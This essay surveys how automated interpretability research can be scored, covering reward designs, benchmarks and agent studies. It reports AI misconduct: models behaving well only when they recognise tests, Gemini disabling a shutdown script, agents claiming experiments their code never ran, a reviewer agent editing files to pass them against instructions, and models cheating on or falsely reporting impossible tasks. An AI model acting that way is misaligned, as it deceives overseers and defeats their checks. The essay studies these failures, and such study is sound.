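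Newer benchmark suites such as SAEBench add practical tests, for example whether an SAE helps remove one piece of knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. Google DeepMind's team also tried SAEs on practical problems, and predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. This mostly turned out to be false, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team learned much more from such failures than from months of improving reconstruction scores, because nobody knew what it meant for reconstruction error to fall somewhat but remain substantial.

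### Planting the answer

Researchers can create a test with a known correct answer by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's planted-fault exercise, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other groups tried to uncover it. Developers can plant quite elaborate goals by training a model on invented documents. A program can then score an agent by the share of planted goals it identifies. This score comes closer than the others to measuring whether the agent has learned something true and important about the model.

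However, a planted goal may leave cruder traces than one that emerged during ordinary training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* endorses hidden-goal tests, but holds research on specially constructed models to a higher standard because their quirks may not generalise. An agent might also find the goal by asking the model clever questions, without looking inside it. Its score would then measure its skill at questioning. To credit an interpretability method, researchers have to compare the same agent's results with and without it.

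### Rewarding a method for being useful

That comparison is the basis of the most detailed public proposal for automating the field, *Prospects for Alignment Automation: Interpretability Case Study* (2025), posted by Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Pfau counts as interpretability any white-box method, meaning one that uses a model's weights or activations, that improves on methods limited to its inputs and outputs. The proposal assumes AI systems about as good as research scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined tasks that take a person a month. They would work as follows:

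1. An R&D agent studies some training tasks and writes an interpretability method in the form of code.
2. The method processes the target model once and stores a representation of it. This is comparable to training an SAE, and its cost doesn't count against the method.
3. A separate execution agent attempts a task that the R&D agent has never seen, without using the method. A program records its accuracy and the compute it uses.
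4. The execution agent attempts the same task with the method and the stored representation.
5. The program turns the gain in accuracy and the saving in compute into a reward. It averages the reward over all the held-out tasks and uses the average to improve the R&D agent.

The tasks are questions about the target model's behaviour that are slow to answer by brute force. One such question is how much each of ten worked examples in a prompt helped the model. The standard measure, the Shapley value, averages an example's contribution over every possible combination of the others. Computing it exactly requires running the model on 1,024 prompts. A method that revealed how the model uses examples might predict the answer from far fewer runs. Other suggested tasks are to predict how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, which of several training samples would reduce its loss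 most, and at what point in an answer it becomes 90 percent confident of its conclusion.

Researchers can find the correct answers by brute force. This takes a lot of computation, but they only have to do it once and can then test any number of methods against the results. Pfau rules out using an AI judge as the target, since an agent optimising against a judge would learn the judge's biases. He accepts that this excludes some of the tasks most relevant to safety, such as searching directly for situations in which a model behaves badly.

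Held-out tasks make it hard to succeed with a collection of techniques that each work on only a few tasks. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect one property very well but usually doesn't help with an unrelated task. To score well, a method has to capture structure that many tasks depend on. The compute saving matters because the execution agent could often solve a held-out task without interpretability, given enough time.

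Pfau writes the reward as

R = E over tasks t [ R_t( E over inputs x [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

E means an average, v is the stored representation, I(x, t, v) is the method's output for input x on task t, and R_t converts the results on that task into a reward. In the detailed protocol, R_t depends on the accuracy gain and the compute saving. The proposal doesn't fix an exact form, but a simple one is

R_t = (accuracy with − accuracy without) + w · (share of compute saved)

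where w is the weight on saving compute. All the numbers in this example are invented, and w is 0.5:

| Held-out task | Accuracy without → with | Compute without → with | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each example in a prompt helped | 0.60 → 0.75 | 100 → 40 | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |
| Which sample to train on | 0.70 → 0.70 | 80 → 60 | 0 + 0.125 = 0.125 |
| Performance with the best prompt | 0.80 → 0.72 | 50 → 55 | −0.08 − 0.05 = −0.13 |

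The average reward is about 0.15. A rival method that loses 0.05 of accuracy on every task but saves 60 percent of the compute would earn more, at −0.05 + 0.30 = 0.25. If w were 0.1, the original method would earn about 0.05 and the rival only 0.01. The choice of w therefore determines which method the agent develops next, and nothing about interpretability determines the right value. Pfau sees a version of this problem and worries that the compute terms may work only if somebody tunes them precisely, which could cost too much.

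About 25 tasks might be enough for training, validation and a final test, though with about eight in each set, luck on one or two could noticeably change the average score. Not every task has to be good, because those that interpretability can't speed up only slow the agent's learning, and researchers can drop any whose answers are too hard to check.

Somebody still has to invent the tasks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) observes that designing measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work, and can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research but not this part. Pfau draws a similar distinction and limits the argument to interpretability, because a researcher who is still trying to define power-seeking has no measure to write down in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*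 (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which Pfau co-wrote, warns that alignment research contains many such fuzzy tasks, and that AI agents could unintentionally produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

### The forecast and the five outcomes

Pfau was 66 percent confident that, between 2027 and 2030, AI would become able to automate open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new approaches. The estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Pfau assumed that this research needs a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours and that horizons double every 100 to 250 days.

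Most of the uncertainty comes from the gap between 40 and 1,000 hours. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, which take 15 months at the fastest rate and more than three years at the slowest. Pfau based the hours on how long researchers spend on new interpretability papers, and wasn't sure how to convert that time into a required horizon. If people could have done parts of a project in parallel, only the longest unbroken part should count, and AI could reach the required horizon sooner.

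The forecast concerns when agents could do the research. For what they would find, Pfau gave probabilities for where progress would first level off for a year, once automated research had begun to succeed on these scores:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation of the network into concepts that correspond to human ones | 5% |
| A general breakdown into features, circuits or something similar that accounts for most of the model's performance | 35% |
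| A bag of separate tools that give people no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that work only on inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Pfau thinks full decompilation would nearly solve alignment. In the 35 percent outcome, the part of the model people could explain would perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. This partial explanation would help tell whether a model is failing a test on purpose, since the structures involved probably overlap with those the agent studied to predict the model's best performance. It might not reveal a plan to pursue some distant goal if every training task involved much shorter texts than the plan would need.

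Pfau, who is optimistic about automating interpretability research, gave a 40 percent chance to outcomes in which people get a systematic account of the model. Pfau gave a combined 40 percent to the next two outcomes, in which the score goes up without people getting such an account.

A commenter from the research group Timaeus argued that the stored representation has to help the execution agent, but people may not be able to understand it. The commenter agreed that the proposal could lead to some kind of automated research, but doubted that it would be interpretability research. Another commenter thought that faithfulness might be easier to automate than comprehensibility, which is partly subjective.

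Pfau conceded that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. He still called it interpretability because the method reads the network's weights and because a fixed execution agent has to be able to use the representation without further training on it. The second requirement rules out a representation that only a specially trained network could decode, but an AI agent may be able to use a table of ten million numbers that a person couldn't understand. The objection that this isn't interpretability seems right to me as a matter of definition, but how much it matters depends on the use. An unreadable method that reliably predicts when a model will fail could still serve as an alarm, though people would need something else to find out why the alarm went off.

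### Scoring an explanation by its length

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has pursued a score that would apply to any kind of explanation. It builds on minimum description length, the idea that a good explanation lets someone describe the facts in fewer bits. ARC calls its version surprise accounting. The total to minimise is

bits needed to state the explanation + bits of surprise that remain once it is known

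If an explanation gives an event probability p, the event carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model chooses between two names in 1,000 sentences. An observer with no explanation gives each choice a 50 percent chance, so the choices carry 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that predicts each choice with 95 percent accuracy leaves about 286 bits. If it takes 200 bits to state, the total is 486, less than half of the original 1,000. A more elaborate explanation that is 99 percent accurate leaves only 81 bits, but if it takes 900 bits to state, the total is 981. A list of all the model's choices leaves no surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so it explains nothing.

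Surprise accounting puts accuracy and simplicity on one scale, which circuit researchers otherwise have to balance by hand. It also removes the need for a large set of held-out tasks, since an explanation that merely memorises the answers is penalised for each one. Pfau thinks that some version of surprise accounting, or perhaps just a penalty on the length of the stored representation, could prevent agents from producing a bag of tools or bypassing the model's internals.

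The number of bits in an explanation depends on the language it is written in. "The name that appears once" is short in English but may be long in a language built for describing matrices. Somebody must choose a language that is fair to circuits, features and methods not yet invented, and Pfau expects this to require a theoretical breakthrough. He prefers held-out tasks because they only have to reward useful methods in practice. A short explanation can also be unreadable, just as a compressed file is much shorter than the text it contains but can't be read directly.

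### What the field is trying to achieve

Researchers who want to understand a network completely need different scores from those who want to fix a particular problem. Gao is in the first group. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what the software is doing, whereas print statements give only a few clues at a time. He also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to carry over better to future models, which may be very different from current ones.

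Gao argues that this programme has good feedback even without a precise definition of full understanding. Capabilities research has advanced quickly although nobody can define general intelligence precisely, and interpretability researchers can likewise raise their scores on measures of feature quality and circuit faithfulness, then replace those measures as flaws appear. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available, which Gao takes as a sign that the field is far from running out of things to measure. But a zero for every attempt is useless to an automated researcher, because it doesn't show which of two failed attempts came closer. Agents would have to start on weaker measures, and people would have to decide when to tighten them. Gao sees a similar difficulty among human researchers, who have little incentive to publish a circuit that passes a harder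 test but looks no more impressive than the last one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable. The commenter argues that to answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer, and that no one can keep that much detail in mind. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious.

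Over the year to December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved to a practical approach, partly because it was disappointed with its own ambitious work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a proxy task on today's models that tracks progress toward it. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is working. It would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely it reconstructs a model's activity.

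*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because it recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

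An automatic score for this shouldn't reward an agent for raising the misbehaviour rate, since the agent could simply find a way to make the model behave worse. According to Nanda and colleagues, the score should measure how well the intervention suppresses the model's awareness of being tested, and the misbehaviour rate should be left as the result to be discovered. But several interventions stopped the model from mentioning the tests without changing its behaviour, so the researchers couldn't tell from this measure alone which intervention to trust and had to explore further.

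The leader of that Anthropic team, Jack Lindsey, finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea but not very helpful for finding one. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent that character. They had to find it before they could set measurable tasks, such as using the direction to make the model harder to manipulate, so an agent that needed a score from the first day would have had nothing to work on.

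Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities over the year to December 2026, and some of its new work is much easier to score than the rest. One part is monitoring for reasoning that models don't write down, which Lindsey considers more urgent after results on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A tool that reads internal activity to catch misbehaviour can be scored fairly easily by how many known cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Lindsey's team also investigates real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and tries to establish what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Nobody planted the cause of these incidents, so there is no known answer to score an explanation against. Researchers can change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour goes away, but people still have to judge whether the explanation is complete.

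### Does practical scoring turn interpretability into ordinary machine learning?

Scoring interpretability by results on practical tasks makes it largely resemble ordinary machine learning research. A researcher picks a task with a measurable result, compares a new method with simple baselines, improves it and checks it on held-out data, just as someone working on a better image classifier would. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. When the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, it read the model's written reasoning, found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and fixed the behaviour with a clearer prompt, without needing to look inside the model. A practical score would give this investigation full credit, which is right if the aim is to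 solve the problem.

Critics fear that the score will displace understanding. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that a field can't keep separate scores for understanding and for successful interventions, because the second takes over. Its example is a type of tool that puts a model's internal activity into words, which may describe thoughts the model never had. Researchers also can't trace which part of the activity led to the description. The post is too pessimistic about tasks in general, since finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an ablation does test understanding. Its argument is stronger against tasks that a researcher can complete without explaining anything.

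This resemblance to capabilities research removes a disadvantage interpretability had for automation. An agent that can improve a training recipe against a test loss can use much the same skills to improve a misbehaviour detector against its error rate. But interpretability gains no advantage over capabilities research, which has always had such numbers and doesn't need people to keep designing new tasks to get them. The two fields can even share a task. One of Pfau's tests is to find which training samples would reduce a model's loss the most, and a method that did this quickly would also help a company train a more capable model.

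## Do interpretability scores track the real goal as well as capabilities scores do?

A score that tracks its goal well may stop doing so once an agent tries thousands of ideas against it. This happens in both fields, but capabilities researchers usually find out sooner, because people who use or pay for a model notice when it is no better than the last one. A wrong explanation of a model can go unnoticed for years.

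### How optimisation spoils a score

Suppose that each method an agent tries has a true quality, and that the score equals this quality plus some error. The method with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also had a favourable error. If quality and error vary independently and both follow bell curves, then on average

real gain = gain in score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V is the variance, a measure of how much each one differs between methods. If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent gain is error. The share of error grows as a field runs out of easy improvements, because the remaining ideas differ less in quality while the error stays the same.

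An agent can even find an apparent gain when none of its ideas work. If it tests 100 useless changes once each, the best one will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average by chance. Something like this happened when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to lower a language model's loss. The last "improvement" in one run was a new random seed, according to a commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Anyone can expose this kind of error by repeating the run with other seeds.

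The post itself describes a worse case, from interpretability. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on improving SAEs for an artificial model. Researchers had built about 16,000 known features into the model, so a program could compute an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the SAE's features activate exactly when the true ones do. Claude raised the score from 0.88 to 0.97 in about two days, with occasional hints. One of its changes had the SAE use what its first reconstruction missed to correct its list of active features once. With more than three corrections, the SAE's reconstruction became more accurate, but its features matched the true ones less well.

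An agent optimising reconstruction accuracy on a real model might have kept the extra corrections, and nobody would have had a list of true features to reveal the mistake. Repeating the run with another seed wouldn't have revealed it, because the error isn't due to chance.

F1 on the artificial model was also a proxy. On real language models, the correction step seemed to break at the strength that had worked best before, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to tell from noise. Training one small SAE may cost $30, but testing one design change properly requires many SAEs and can cost more than $1,000.

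### When mistakes come to light

Developers can game capabilities benchmarks too, for example by training a model on questions that resemble the test. But a programmer who then uses the model will find that its code doesn't work, and may switch to a competitor. Companies also catch many failures before release by testing a method at a larger scale. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a training method that agents developed on small models. The method gave no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

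Customer feedback is slow and sometimes misleading. Revenue depends on price and marketing as well as quality, and users may prefer a model that flatters them. But a company that adopts a recipe expected to halve training costs will soon see whether it does.

When a researcher misdescribes an attention head, the model works as before, and the description stays in the literature until somebody has a reason to check it. Explanations that people use get more feedback, but that feedback can expose some errors more readily than others. If a company builds a deception detector on a mistaken account of how the model represents deception, false alarms will annoy people and prompt an investigation, but misses may go unnoticed because successful deception looks like normal behaviour.

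### Agreement with published explanations

An obvious way to score an interpretability agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested this on six circuits that people had already analysed. The circuits had between 8 and 64 attention heads, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

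The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the parts in each circuit and had to work out what each part did. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could see which words an attention head attended to, translate the model's intermediate state into the words that state made most likely, or replace a part's activity with its activity on a different prompt. It used its tools 6,382 times, or about 14 times per analysis. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to have the same function. GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to a description in the original paper.

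The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results, and Claude wrote its explanation in one go, with no chance to test it.

This could mean that the agent's own experiments were useless, but the score couldn't have detected their value because the judge saw only the agent's conclusion. In the task about Mary and John, the agent tried replacing the people with a company and its client to see whether a head responded to names or to grammatical roles. That is a sensible experiment, and it gives the agent better grounds for its conclusion than guessing would.

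The published answers were also less reliable than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the earlier researchers.

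Another problem was that the models could remember published results. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their functions. GPT-5, which acted as the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because it never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes. For a different circuit, which it showed no sign of remembering, Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm. Guessing is fairly easy when the judge has only two to seven descriptions to choose from.

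To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its evidence. They gave it

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

and raised α from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because memory filled the gaps or because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

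Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that decide where a head looks, then separately those that decide what it passes on, and average the two changes in the model's predictions. This gives a distance between any two heads. For each head, they compute

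(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The average over all heads is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative if many heads are in the wrong group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
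| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The figures for the two systems are averages over repeated runs. The experts usually did better than either system, which suggests that the score measures something real, but even the experts' groups scored far below 1. The test also doesn't measure whether a group is described correctly, so an agent that correctly groups five heads but describes their function wrongly loses no points.

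Claude Opus 4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can now do. The problems with the answer key have probably gotten worse, since the published papers are more likely to be in newer models' training data.

### Checking the code as well as the report

An agent's report may describe experiments that never took place. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) found this when they examined three projects, two by agents and one by people, for *MechEvalAgent*. Agents reported ablation studies that their code had not run, or reported causal validation after a check that involved no intervention. Tan describes one "validation" that only checked whether each part of the proposed circuit was on the list of parts supplied at the start. Ablation is among the best evidence an interpretability researcher can offer, so someone who read only the report would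 have trusted these claims too much.

MechEvalAgent, the group's automated reviewer, therefore reads and runs the code. It makes three kinds of check:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree with one another.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh AI session that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for at least one new model or new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

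Bai and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, half replications of known results and half investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People had written the other ten. Human experts found 87 faults, and the reviewer found 67 of these and 51 others. When the researchers stopped it from running code, or from seeing the code at all, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80 percent to about 45 percent.

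Some of the faults were severe. In a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, ablating a supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts. A third agent calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer found no problem with this. The agent got 0.66, whereas the full dataset gave 0.72.

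People made similar mistakes. Their projects passed 79 percent of the checks on average, compared with about 75 percent for the agents' projects. One published project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. The clearest difference was that none of the agents' projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests, while 60 percent of the human projects did.

The automated reviewer is also biased toward leniency. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it still tended to avoid negative feedback when a case was unclear. The experts also found 20 faults that it missed. Those experts were three of the study's authors, and only one checked each project, so the count of 87 is uncertain too. Tan admits that the group doesn't know how to evaluate the automated reviewer.

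An agent doing capabilities research could also invent an experiment or hide a bad result, but rerunning the experiment verifies more of the agent's claim than it does in interpretability. If a second run confirms that a training recipe lowers test loss, the main claim is true at that scale. An interpretability agent may correctly report that ablating a head lowers performance by 40 percent and still be wrong about what the head does, and a second run would not reveal the mistake. The generalisability check is meant to catch such mistakes, but an explanation can pass it on a single new example, and the experts sometimes thought the check was too shallow.

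### Feedback that is safe to collect

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute gives a more general reason to expect trouble, arguing that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients, for example, shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently than a person would.

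Griffin thinks that capabilities researchers can get feedback that is reasonably direct and reasonably safe to collect. A company that wants an AI to make money could train it to increase the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole business. Each step measures the goal more directly and puts more money at risk, but even at the last step a careless company could survive several failures. Vague tasks also get feedback, since good research ideas are hard to recognize at first but eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting the feedback is safe, not that the resulting AI would be.

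The most direct test of alignment research would be to release a superintelligent AI and see whether it turned against people, but if it did, there might be no second attempt. Safe alternatives, such as asking experts whether a piece of research looks good, may not track the goal.

How far this applies to interpretability depends on the claim. An agent can safely test a claim about what an attention head does in GPT-2 small by intervening on the model. But nobody can directly test whether a detector will catch deception in a model much more capable than today's until such a model exists, and by then people may be relying on the detector.

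Planted properties, such as the hidden goal in Anthropic's exercise, can give direct and safe feedback, because researchers can put them in a model too weak to do harm. But they may differ from natural ones. *SynthSAEBench*, which introduced the artificial model used in the Claude experiment, describes it as a "controlled lower-bound test". An SAE design that fails on a model built to suit SAEs is unlikely to work on a real one, but success is much weaker evidence, as the trouble with Claude's correction step shows. Similarly, a method that fails to find a planted goal will probably miss natural ones, but finding a planted goal is much weaker evidence that it would find them.

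Researchers can also get safe feedback from natural behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models, then edits the prompt to see what changes it. A good explanation of the behaviour should predict the result of each edit. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is encouraging for the evaluation of interpretability, because the test exposed the tools' failure without anyone having to plant a behaviour in the model. But the test works only for behaviour that a change of prompt can bring out, and a model that was hiding its goals well might not show any.

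Griffin says that much depends on how different future models are from present ones. If each new model resembles the last, researchers can test a detector on today's models and expect it to work on the next. A large jump in capability would make those tests much less informative. A reader replying to Griffin finds it reassuring that progress has so far been fast but continuous. That is a good reason to expect a detector to still work after one new model, but a weaker reason to expect it to work after ten, particularly if agents produce them within a year.

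### Research by ease of evaluation

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear metric has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes correct predictions. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, they can only think and argue about a claim, because no experiment or proof can settle it.

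Capabilities research includes a lot of the first kind of work and some of the second. Carlsmith puts most empirical alignment research in the second, including Anthropic's circuit tracing and its exercise in finding a goal planted in a model. He is fairly optimistic about this kind of work because people have a good record of evaluating science when they can run experiments.

This seems right for ordinary interpretability work, such as finding a circuit or comparing two detectors. It is less reassuring about the final step, which is concluding from the findings that a model is safe. Carlsmith thinks that making such a safety case is at least partly conceptual work, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

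Carlsmith replies to pessimists that evaluation problems slow capabilities research too. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. If a company asks its AI for a plan to build more advanced AI, the AI might also flatter the company by building on its mistaken ideas, and the plan would fail. But as he says, a flaw in a safety case could be catastrophic, while a failed training run usually wastes time and money. Companies may also get around the problem by training AI on tasks with clear metrics until its skills carry over to vaguer tasks. By the time AI could do good conceptual work, it might then be powerful enough to be dangerous.

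So the reply makes the gap between the fields smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Poor evaluation reduces how much AI can speed up research in both, but probably reduces it more in interpretability.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic than Carlsmith, even assuming that no AI is deliberately sabotaging the research. They worry most about fuzzy alignment research tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much evidence a probe's result provides about a model's alignment. An agent trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of its remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss.

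Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For instance, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test", and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If agents begin to design metrics as well as optimise them, a flaw in one metric will spread to all the research that uses it. Reviewers will also have far more work to read.

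Current models make many visible mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can easily catch these mistakes because they know the tasks are impossible. They have no such check when an agent judges how far an interpretability result will generalise.

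Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and agents produce ten interpretability studies that all find no sign of it. With invented numbers, say that each study always gives this result for an honest model and gives it half the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Now add a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on a false assumption about how models represent goals, in which case they would find nothing whether the model was scheming or not. The chance of scheming is then

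(0.9/1,024 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9 percent

which is more than ninety times higher. Another thousand studies with the same assumption would leave it at about 9 percent. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know what those assumptions are.

In most sciences, later experiments would eventually reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because people may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They suggest testing agents on research finished after the agents' training data ends. This would also reduce the problem of memorised answers that Haklay and colleagues found. But such tests only cover questions that people have answered correctly.

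Reviewers who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors can trust it less. This makes a false sense of safety less likely, but a huge increase in interpretability studies may then produce a much smaller increase in knowledge. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 2.2 hours to review each project. At that rate, a company whose agents finished 1,000 projects a week would need about 55 full-time reviewers, who would still miss some faults. A capabilities team with 1,000 new training recipes could rank them by test loss and have people examine only the best few.

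## How well do AI agents do interpretability research?

AI agents can run many standard interpretability experiments, though they often misread the results. They can improve an existing method when a program scores each attempt, but some of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and others come partly from gaming the score. Agents have made a few new findings with existing methods, but there is much less evidence that they can invent a fundamentally new method.

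### From neuron labels to research agents

The first attempts at automation covered single steps. In 2023 Steven Bills and coauthors had a language model write and score labels for neurons, a procedure that researchers later applied to SAE features. That year Arthur Conmy and coauthors published ACDC, a program that finds the circuit behind a behaviour by testing a network's connections and pruning those that don't affect the behaviour. Faster methods, which estimate the importance of all the connections at once, have largely replaced it. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and coauthors presented MAIA, an agent that went further by choosing and running its own experiments on parts of image models. Newer agents do this for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists systems that discover features, look for hidden behaviour and explain whole circuits.

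### Finding one feature among 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten agents could use a standard tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The agents worked with an existing SAE that has 131,072 features and was built for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filings or cats, and the agent has to find the feature that best represents it. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, and a program either returns the features that the texts activate most or measures particular features that the agent wants to compare. The agent has no internet access and must submit one feature at the end.

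A program compares this feature with one that human experts chose. The first score, for prominence, is

100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

where r is a feature's average position when the program orders all the features by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept. A feature in the same position as the experts' scores 100, and one three times as far down the list scores 50. The second score, for selectivity, is 100 if every text about the concept activates the feature more than every other text does, and 0 if the feature does no better than chance. For the third, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, which is called steering. GPT-4o rates how far the output turns towards the concept, and the score is the improvement over an unsteered model or a random direction, whichever does better.

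| Agent | Overall | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

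The top three are less than a point apart, which is within the variation between runs. All the agents score fairly close to the experts on selectivity but far below them on steering.

Some of the steering gap probably comes from the design of the test. The agents could measure activations but couldn't try steering before they submitted a feature, while at least some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering presets. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to limit garbled output, but didn't adjust it for the experts' features. An agent that could test its candidates by steering would probably do better.

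The agents also misread their own data, which is harder to excuse. In one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81) and had no effect when used for steering. In a task about clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 wrote a medical history without symptoms as a control. Its feature responded to this text at 70.25, but the agent dismissed the response as negligible in its report.

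Agents also did some good experimental work. When Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature, one candidate scored 32.92 on sentences about cats. Opus 5 then tested it on "Copycat killer", where it scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", where it scored 24.54. Opus 5 concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", and chose the experts' feature instead.

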